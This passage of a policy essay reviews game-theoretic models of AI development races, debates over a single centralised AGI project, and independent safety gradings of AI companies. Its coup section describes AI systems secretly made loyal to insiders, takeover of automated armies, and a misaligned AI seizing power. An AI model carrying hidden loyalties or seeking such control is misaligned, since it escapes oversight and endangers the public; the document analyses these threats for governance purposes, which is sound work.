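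The formula also assumes that the better performer always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they are close. On balance, open information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, so the 2013 warning about too much information applies mainly to an extreme case.

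A lead can also push the laggard to take more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology and must decide when to deploy it. A state that deploys the most powerful version it can build is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits and the lead keeps the risk down. If they are very hostile and the laggard is still fairly capable, the laggard takes the risk, and the leader may take more risks too in order to finish first. In that case, the race becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because the laggard can then get the same performance from technology it understands better.

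So setting a hostile rival back a little could be worse than either leaving it alone or setting it back a long way. Stafford and colleagues warn against using this result as a guide to adjusting the gap, and suggest that reducing enmity may be a better option. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk.

They also show that safer technology can increase the danger. In one of their examples, both states always deploy the most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. Cutting the risk from 18% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because the laggard would then deploy as well. A careful developer that publishes its safety techniques could in principle have the same effect, though a large enough improvement would still lower the overall risk.

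The gap between leader and laggard also affects whether a bargain is possible. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, consider a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. According to Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the leader has a reason to offer this pact only if the laggard is not too close behind.

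### How many developers there are

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, studies the number of firms more closely. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes the firm more likely to reach AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom" if it does.

Splitting the same total resources among more firms makes each firm put a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

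With enough firms, the risk gets so high that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms keep racing. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it if doom is avoided, doom is worth −400 to every firm, and the risk of doom is 30%. Building AGI is then worth (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 400) = −50. But if a rival builds it instead, the firm bears the same risk without the prize, which is worth −120. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather do it first. In UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account of the paper, Dziuda gives much the same explanation for why some executives warn about AI while rushing to develop it.

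The critical market size is the number of firms at which winning the race stops being worth anything. If every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner in the model, but the risk of doom at arrival falls when there are fewer firms than the critical number and rises when there are more. Presumably a firm with a valuable prize to win spends enough of the extra resources on safety to protect it, while a firm in a crowded race spends more of them on speed. Giving developers more chips could therefore help or hurt depending on how many developers there are, and nobody knows whether the real number is above or below the critical one.

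Adding competitors does not increase recklessness in every model. Polborn, one of the three, reached nearly the opposite result in an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, players engage in an activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors creates the danger, but adding more makes them less reckless. Whether a level of activity can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player, and all the players end up choosing the same level. If that is right, making a careful developer bigger does little good while a reckless one is still in the race.

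*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition affects the risk of catastrophe in the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be about 4%.

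Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are illustrations, not forecasts. The comparisons are more useful. If every company kept racing but used 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would still be 54%. In this model, companies that race while doing more safety work are much more dangerous than companies that do an ordinary amount but have agreed to slow down.

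### Backing the safer developer

The simplest argument for backing a safer developer uses a weighted average. Let q be the probability that the safer developer finishes first, a the risk of disaster if it does, and b the risk if its rival does. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the total risk is qa + (1 − q)b.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose q is 0.5, a is 10% and b is 30%:

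| Situation | q | a | b | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| The safer developer gets backing, and nobody hurries | 0.7 | 10% | 30% | 16% |
| The safer developer gets backing, and both hurry | 0.7 | 15% | 40% | 22.5% |

The backing lowers the overall risk by four percentage points, which is the increase in q multiplied by the difference between the two risks (0.2 × 20). With q at 0.7, an equal rise of more than four points in both risks outweighs this reduction.

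The backed developer now wins 70% of the time, so if it alone hurries, a rise of less than six percentage points in its own risk is enough to cancel the benefit. If only the rival hurries, its risk would have to rise by more than thirteen points to do the same. People who back a careful company should therefore worry most about whether it will stay careful.

The size of the safety difference also matters. If the risks were 10% and 15% instead of 10% and 30%, the same backing would lower the overall risk by only one percentage point, and very little extra haste would cancel that reduction.

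In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer chooses how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Using compute x for performance gives p = B·x^β, and using compute y for safety gives s = A·y^α / p^θ. B and A measure how productive the compute is, and β and α measure how output grows as compute increases. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s), so a safety of 9 means 90%.

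The paper also models a subsidy that makes compute cheaper for one developer. It calls a developer safety-conscious if the developer believes that safety is hard to achieve (that A is low). If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival wrongly thinks safety is very easy, the safety-conscious developer is the better one to subsidise. If it is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rival, subsidising it often makes a disaster more likely. If the losers can cause disasters too, even a much more safety-conscious developer isn't always the right one to subsidise.

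If a safety-conscious developer is one that considers a disaster worse than its rival does, it is often better to subsidise the reckless developer. A reckless developer cuts corners to keep up when it is behind, and can take a little more care when it is ahead. The careful developer cuts safety less when it is behind, so leaving it behind is less dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues found one kind of help that always worked. If one developer gets compute so cheaply that nobody else can compete, it can stop worrying about performance, and the chance of disaster falls towards zero. This assumes the developer wants performance only in order to win. A company that also profits from having a more powerful AI system might keep pursuing performance. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving their model for many sets of numbers but did not prove them in general.

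If AI companies resemble this model, modest help for a moderately safer developer is the riskiest policy, and people mostly argue about moderate differences in safety. Overwhelming help would do more to prevent accidents, but it would also leave that developer with no serious competitor.

A careful developer can also influence the others by slowing down instead of growing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Neither result shows that a careful company should be in front, but both fit the race to the top better than the subsidy model does, because a company that slows down puts less pressure on its rivals, while one with cheaper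 compute puts more pressure on them.

### Would the leader slow down?

A safer leader helps most if it uses its lead to wait. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would wait. In their model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate as researchers learn more. If the more advanced firm's capability is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the further above it is, the greater the risk.

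The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When the firms pace themselves, the leader goes a certain distance above the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the follower races. A leader that behaves this way makes the world safer by letting its lead shrink, which complicates the case for keeping it as far ahead as possible.

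Pacing is harder if firms can hide new models for a while, because one firm can then build a larger advantage before the other responds. Openness helps in this model but does harm in the 2013 model, because the 2013 teams choose their safety level once, while these firms can watch each other and react. Embedded evaluators might therefore make pacing easier, provided rivals also learn what the evaluators find.

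Whether firms stop racing also depends on how much they trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can't be sure whether a rival is rational or would never stop. With little trust, both firms carry on until disaster is certain. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms will very probably stop. A company could therefore reduce the danger, even from second place, by being known as one that would stop. But a government that describes its rival as incapable of restraint gives its own developers a reason never to stop.

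Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states choosing between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In the paper's model, racing has an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control. If C is 10, the expected loss from racing is 1.5, which is more than even a certain win is worth, so each state would rather pause if the other does.

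If the states don't think losing control of AI would be very bad, what they do depends on the gap between them. When they are nearly even, both race. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. American opponents of a slowdown fear this situation, although the leader here pauses because it still expects to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that fear of catastrophe does not restrain developers in a winner-takes-all race. A catastrophe harms a player equally whether that player or a rival causes it, so the harm cancels out of the decision. In the example with a prize of 100, the firm was better off by 70 if it won than if its rival did, and that difference would still be 70 if the catastrophe were ten times as bad. Fear can restrain a developer only if the developer's own restraint makes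 catastrophe less likely. Roussel and colleagues meet this condition by assuming that a joint pause is completely safe, which is why their result is more hopeful.

### One winner, known motives and a fixed field

Most of these models have one prize and one winner. Frontier AI has so far had several profitable competitors, and the leader has changed every few months. If a lead lasts only until the next release, developers have less reason to take a terrible risk to win it, but the leader also never reaches a point where it has won and is free to be careful.

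The models also mostly assume that developers know what their rivals want. Jensen and colleagues assume that each developer knows exactly what its rival believes about safety. But real companies want to impress customers, recruits and regulators, so they have good reasons to look more careful than they are. *Racing to Ruin* allows for doubt about a rival's motives and finds that this doubt alone can cause a disaster.

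Developers in these models also rarely change character. But a real company that receives billions of dollars because it is careful may acquire shareholders and executives who care less about safety, or a government may take it over. Its employees may also leave and found another competitor. Jensen and colleagues point out that nobody can enter or leave the race in their model.

Most of the models leave out power concentration, because disaster is the only harm to everyone that they include. Enmity measures how much the losing competitors mind a rival's success, but not how much the rest of the population minds it.

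No model can identify the safer developer either, because the modeller has to supply that information at the start. If the modeller in the worked example assigned the 10% and 30% risks to the wrong developers, the same backing would raise the total risk from 20% to 24%. Someone who is 75% sure of their choice can expect to reduce the risk by only two percentage points instead of four, and a two-point rise in both developers' risks would cancel that reduction.

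## One project or many: analyses of concentrated control

In many of the race models, AI development is safer with fewer developers, which raises the possibility of having only one. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI.

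Nobody has run such a project, so there are no results to measure. Analysts instead reason about how governments, companies and rivals would probably behave, and several call their own work rough or unfinished.

### One Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares one project with several. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI. Hadshar and Davidson use "centralisation" to mean either merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leading one, and they mostly use "Western" to mean American.

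A single project would have no Western competitors, so it would have less reason to neglect safety to beat them. Hadshar and Davidson expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain several companies without merging them. A merger would also end any competition between companies to be safer, and remove their reasons to scrutinise each other's systems.

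A single American project could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling compute might give the US a bigger lead, and so more time to pause later. But China might centralise too, and might do it faster. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and so could China, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Even with a bigger lead, a government that had created the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment. Qian's conversations in Washington suggest this is a realistic worry.

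Information security matters because a thief who copies a model's weights gets the model. One project would have fewer systems to defend, though if it grew much bigger than the separate companies combined, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. It could expect the government's best protection, but it would also attract more serious attacks, possibly earlier. Hadshar and Davidson think that the weights would be harder to steal but thieves would try harder. They expect centralisation to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has plenty of skill and a strong motive.

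The government could also protect several companies without merging them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that no AI company had then reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is needed to keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out the most capable states requires the fifth level. Staff might then have to work in windowless rooms, leave their phones outside and disclose their finances and foreign friendships. A company that did this alone would lose employees to its competitors, so Belfield expects companies to do it only if the government helps and requires all of them to. This is a good argument for government involvement, but it doesn't show that there should be only one project.

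Hadshar and Davidson oppose centralisation mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors, so few outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. The public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because competition pushes companies to sell better products sooner and for less. The project would also be closer to the government, because the president can give each project more attention when there are fewer of them.

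A well-designed project could reduce these problems. It could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But companies in a competitive market have to sell their products to survive, whereas a monopoly would provide this access only as long as the policy lasted. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

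They conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralisation would be good or bad, but that it is probably bad on balance. They don't expect it to make an AI takeover much less likely, because they think China would respond by speeding up, though they say this is one of the points they could be wrong about. If China lacks the compute to speed up, which is quite possible given America's lead in compute, centralisation might increase America's lead and reduce racing.

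Some people want to start designing a good central project now because they think centralisation is inevitable. They argue that training costs keep rising and that the government will want control of something so important to national security. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs imply fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. The government could also get what it wants through contracts, as it does with arms manufacturers.

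### The objection from extra chances

Commenters on the analysis thought it had missed an important argument. Each AGI project is another chance to build a misaligned system, so if one such system is enough for a catastrophe, the world should want as few projects as possible.

If each project independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 23% with five. This would be a strong argument for having fewer projects if the risks were independent, but they probably aren't. The companies use similar methods, hire each other's staff and read the same research, so a flaw in one company's approach may well exist in the others'. If all the projects succeed or fail together, the total risk with five is still 5%.

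The objection also assumes that other AI systems of similar ability couldn't stop the misaligned one, and that a merged project would be as careful as each of the separate ones. If the merged project were less careful and had a 15% risk of misalignment, it would be slightly worse than three independent projects with a 5% risk each. Still, the projects' risks can't be perfectly correlated, so extra projects probably add some risk, and Hadshar and Davidson should have counted it.

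Another commenter pointed out, much as Tegmark does about racing, that Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends on a low chance of AI takeover. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10% and admit that they have not modelled the trade-off. Someone who puts that risk at 50% could accept everything they say about power and still prefer one project, if it would be substantially safer.

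A commenter argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief needs to steal from only one. This is a better objection than the general claim that one project is easier to defend, since even a strict government would struggle to make every company as secure as the best one.

Some commenters had the opposite worry, that the government would put the wrong person in charge. Unlike a company with a reckless chief executive, a single national project with a reckless director would have no competitors in the West.

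### How a small group could take power

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A coup fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse to fire on crowds or carry out illegal orders. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is about how advanced AI could remove this protection.

One way to seize power is to replace the people whose cooperation a leader needs. If AI systems do the work of the army and the civil service and obey the leader, he or she no longer has to persuade anyone. Another way is to give AI systems secret loyalties. They would appear to serve their users while serving the person who had tampered with them, perhaps an executive or an engineer at the developer. If the army then bought these systems, that person would in effect have an army. A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan and carry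 out a takeover that nobody else had the means to resist.

People who did not build the AI could also use it to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists several ways to take over an automated army, including political subversion, instructions inserted by insiders and cyberattacks. It also describes how a country or company could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one without violence. The leader could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power generation before others saw their value, file huge numbers of patents, and influence regulation in its favour.

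*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system. Without oversight, they gradually start using it to gain power for themselves. Their plot needs only a handful of people, while an ordinary coup needs many, any of whom might talk. Power could also shift without a plot if a government came to depend on a company's AI for its most important operations.

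No such coup has happened, and the scenarios differ in how large a lead in AI the plotters would need. Exclusive access is dangerous only if their AI is far better than everyone else's, so competitors that are a few months apart provide real protection. Competition does much less against loyal AI, because a government could buy ordinary AI systems from any of several companies, have them obey the president and slowly dismiss the people who might have refused an order. Preventing that requires laws about whom government AI may obey, however many developers there are.

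A single project would make secret loyalties and exclusive access easier. It would not have to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, and fewer independent experts could discover that someone had tampered with those models.

One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that an attempted coup would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with weapons and institutions, and they couldn't easily use other people to check those systems. If so, a project that prevents coups also prevents some losses of control over AI, and Hadshar and Davidson may underestimate the importance of their argument.

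### A company, a government or a coalition

According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), if AI starts improving itself very quickly, the first project to build AGI might become so much more powerful than everyone else that it is in effect a world government. Forethought considers this likely enough to plan for, but doesn't claim that it will happen.

A company is the least likely to get that far, because its government has an army, can monitor it and can take it over. Nobody can do that to a powerful government, although other countries could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking. A coalition of governments would be even harder to stop from outside, because it would have more military power, might control the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer strong countries to oppose it.

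The order is reversed for a takeover from within. Corporate governance was not designed to restrain political power. A company's AI might obey the chief executive, who could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. A democratic government has better checks and more legitimacy, but it can become authoritarian. If one government in a coalition became authoritarian, the others could resist.

Forethought prefers the coalition in this scenario, partly because it expects a government to seize any company that came close to AGI, which would result in a hasty national project without allies. This is plausible, but the coalition's advantage depends on its smaller members having some power that the largest can't take away. Without that power, the coalition would in effect be a national project run by its largest member.

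Forethought would limit the coalition to democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters, which multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million. Including all eight billion people would multiply that number by less than a hundred. This argument makes excluding most of humanity look like a small loss, and the people excluded would be unlikely to agree.

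### What the designs would leave in place

The proposals for sharing control differ in how much they let allies restrain the United States. The table compares three of them with the alternative of regulating several companies:

| Design | Who decides | Who is left out | What check remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led allied public-private partnership | The US government, after consulting allies and companies | China and other adversaries | Allies and companies can object or leave |
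| Multilateral project of democracies | Member governments, with fixed and weighted votes | Authoritarian countries, which get benefits but little formal power | Members can oppose each other, and the terms expire |
| "Intelsat for AGI" | The United States on ordinary matters, and the United States with most founding allies on major ones | Companies, which can own shares but not vote, and countries that refuse the rules | Supermajority votes, divided model weights and kill switches |
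| Several regulated companies | Each company, within limits set by regulators | Foreign governments and most of the public | Competitors, customers, regulators and courts |

Belfield proposes the allied partnership. He compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet, in which American allies shared the cost and got some access while the United States stayed in charge. It would start with a pilot project, grow if that succeeded and eventually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield ranks it ahead of private and national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and preventing misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to the debate rather than its resolution.

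The allies' main protection is that they can leave and take their resources with them. The threat to leave is serious at first, because the United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. It weakens once the chips are in American data centres, where Belfield would put them. By the time the project had built something dangerous, leaving might achieve very little.

Belfield also expected costs to push governments into sharing. He wrote in 2024 that even the largest firms would have to risk the whole company to build a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars. America's biggest technology companies are now spending on that scale, so governments don't seem to need a joint project to pay for frontier AI. The argument for the partnership must now depend on legitimacy and control.

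In Forethought's multilateral project, the terms would be temporary, because people will be better at designing a world government after more thought and with AI's help. Votes would be fixed in advance, because a country might otherwise outvote everyone by multiplying its population very quickly, for example with digital citizens. Votes would also be weighted, because if every country had an equal vote, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that weights that are fair today could become very unfair later.

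Intelsat suggests that something like this could work. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to build a global satellite communications network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had 60.1% of the votes at first and could never fall below 50.5%. On fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of allies with another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so some European members had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the additional share required fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches.

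Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, and its network covered every continent by 1969. The founding terms were temporary, and the permanent terms that took effect in 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%. So the United States agreed to share a strategic technology that it dominated, and later accepted less control over it. But it couldn't have used communications satellites to dominate its partners. If AGI is as powerful as the supporters of a joint project fear, the leading member would be renegotiating when it needed the others least.

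William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, adapts the model in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban frontier training outside the project. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that China would then join as an ordinary member. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the equity, and those that did not agree would lose all AI-related trade.

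The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other founders, eight allies, would have 15% between them, so if every share carried a vote, they and the United States would together have 67%, just over two-thirds. But companies could buy up to 23% of the shares without getting any votes. If they bought the full 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5%, and would reach two-thirds of the votes alone. It would still need five of its eight allies to reach two-thirds of the founders, so the founders' agreement is the more dependable check.

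Besides giving the founding countries votes, MacAskill would divide the encrypted model weights among them, so that unlocking the weights required two-thirds to agree. He would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches in the data centres. These measures are much harder to ignore than a treaty. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, and half of the computing power would be on American soil. The United States might also refuse to let foreign leaders switch off its data centres, so MacAskill mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

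One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop the technology spreading from a multilateral project. MacAskill agrees that more participants could make security harder. In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has also become less keen on his own proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have limited effects, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for an international project and strengthen the case for regulated companies.

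With several companies, the main danger is that the leader automates its research and gets so far ahead that the others no longer restrain it. Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It might also have to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. These rules would limit the leader's power by keeping its rivals close, but in many of the race models, close rivals make a leader less careful. Every sale would also give thieves another place to steal the weights from.

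An intermediate design might avoid some of this. A central project would do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with several companies that would adapt and sell them. The most dangerous step would happen in one place, and customers could still choose between suppliers. The project would still have the models before anyone else, so it would need protection against secret loyalties and misuse by its staff.

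### Safety inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AGI development. She asks how to make such a project safer if it happens, and bases her answers partly on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. In these interviews, the researcher prepares some questions but can follow up on the answers. She doesn't report how many people she interviewed or how she chose them, so her recommendations are expert advice and not a survey of the field. She recommends seven features:

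| Feature | What the project would do |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Make technical teams report at regular intervals, after set increases in compute and whenever dangerous abilities appear, and protect employees who dissent |
| Pause protocols | Let any technical employee halt a training run, and require more senior approval for longer pauses |
| Board oversight | Give a civilian board of technical experts legal power to refuse larger training runs and risky internal uses |
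| Audit and risk monitoring | Have one team check the safety practices and a separate team estimate the risk at each stage |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises such as theft, threats of war or an internal coup |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check compliance with treaties that limit AI |
| Automated research plan | Limit the authority of AI researchers and how much they speed up the work |

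Many of these have precedents in other dangerous work. Toyota lets anyone on its production line stop the line, and US nuclear regulators have a formal process for hearing employees' technical objections. The geopolitics division is a response to the Manhattan Project, where some scientists later concluded that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the division separate from the teams building AGI, because those teams might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.

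The pause rules would probably have the largest effect. Before each major step, such as starting a training run or using a new model for research, the technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. The board could approve the step only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so a project following her rules would have to pause. A government that had created the project to beat China would be under great pressure to weaken the rules rather than pause.

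She thinks a single project could keep such rules more easily than several companies could, because no less careful domestic competitor could overtake it. But the rules mainly protect against accidents. She largely leaves power concentration out of scope, though she does limit the board to technical safety and ask the geopolitics division to plan for a coup by insiders, which might require emergency shutdowns or military intervention. She models the board on a nuclear safety body whose members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. If the president were misusing the project, the military would be on the president's side, and the main protection would be a board the president had helped choose.

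## How independent reviewers grade developers on safety

Any plan to back the safer developers depends on identifying them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the most comprehensive attempts to do so. The institute, which Tegmark heads, published this fourth edition in July 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Each indicator is a collection of facts about one topic, such as whistleblowing rules or rewards for people who report flaws. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and respond to them.

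The grading has three steps:

1. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a 35-question survey, which five of them answered.
2. Seven outside experts read the evidence for the domains they know about and gave each company a letter grade in each one. They graded against an absolute standard, so every company could in principle have got an A.
3. The institute turned the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the domains.

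| Developer | Country | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D- | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | D- | F | No |
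| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F | F | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

Anthropic came first with only a C+. It led mainly because it discloses more than the others and has a more detailed framework. OpenAI did best on risk assessment because it tests for more dangers and works with more outside testers. However, it told the institute that the outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for a while. No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials compare people with and without the AI to measure how much it helps them do something harmful.

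Companies scored lowest on existential safety, meaning readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for it. Those three scored above the rest mostly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers.

### Countries and companies

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. The American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of one American and one Chinese company. This gives some support to the view that American developers are more careful.

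But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread almost twice as large as the gap between the two averages. xAI scored lower than both Z.ai and Alibaba. A policy that helps American developers as a group, as export controls do, helps xAI as well as Anthropic. Being based in a democracy doesn't reliably predict a good score either, since Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules.

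The ranking also changes quickly. The Independent reported that Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades in the previous edition, from December 2025. By July, xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh and Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth. With so few companies, one can change a national average a lot. Without xAI, the American average would be 2.07.

The gap between the countries looks quite different from one domain to another. These averages use the published letter grades, which the institute seems to round down, so they are slightly low for both countries:

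| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Companies in the two countries score nearly the same on current harms, the domain that depends most on what the models do. That domain covers safety benchmark results, protection of safeguards and user privacy, serious incidents, and military use. The gap is largest for risk assessment, where a company gets credit for tests it has run and disclosed.

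The evidence does not show that Chinese and American models are equally safe. xAI and Meta lower the American average, xAI because people used its Grok model to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and Meta because of its record on child safety. American companies may also face more lawsuits and investigative reporting, which would make their harms easier to find. Still, most of the American lead in the Index comes from testing, policies and disclosure.

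### Grading the written policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers only policies. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise ("we will") earns more than a vague one ("we may consider"). They published their reasons for all 780 scores, whereas the institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential.

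Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice already in use in the industry on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The five companies that also appear in the Index scored as follows:

| Developer | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
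| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

xAI's written policy scores as high as Anthropic's on analysing risks and almost as high on identifying them, but it contains very little on how xAI would respond to them. Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI because of its governance, which includes a named officer responsible for the policy. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and none scored 25% or more on stating how much risk it would accept.

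The scores are low partly because the standard comes from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. The ranking is more informative than the level of the scores, and it matches the Index's except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. But the two gradings are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own frameworks domain. The gaps between companies also differ, with xAI's score about a quarter of Anthropic's in the Index and about half of it in the SaferAI study.

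G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The help may well have improved G42's policy, but the case also suggests that a company can raise its grade by learning what graders look for.

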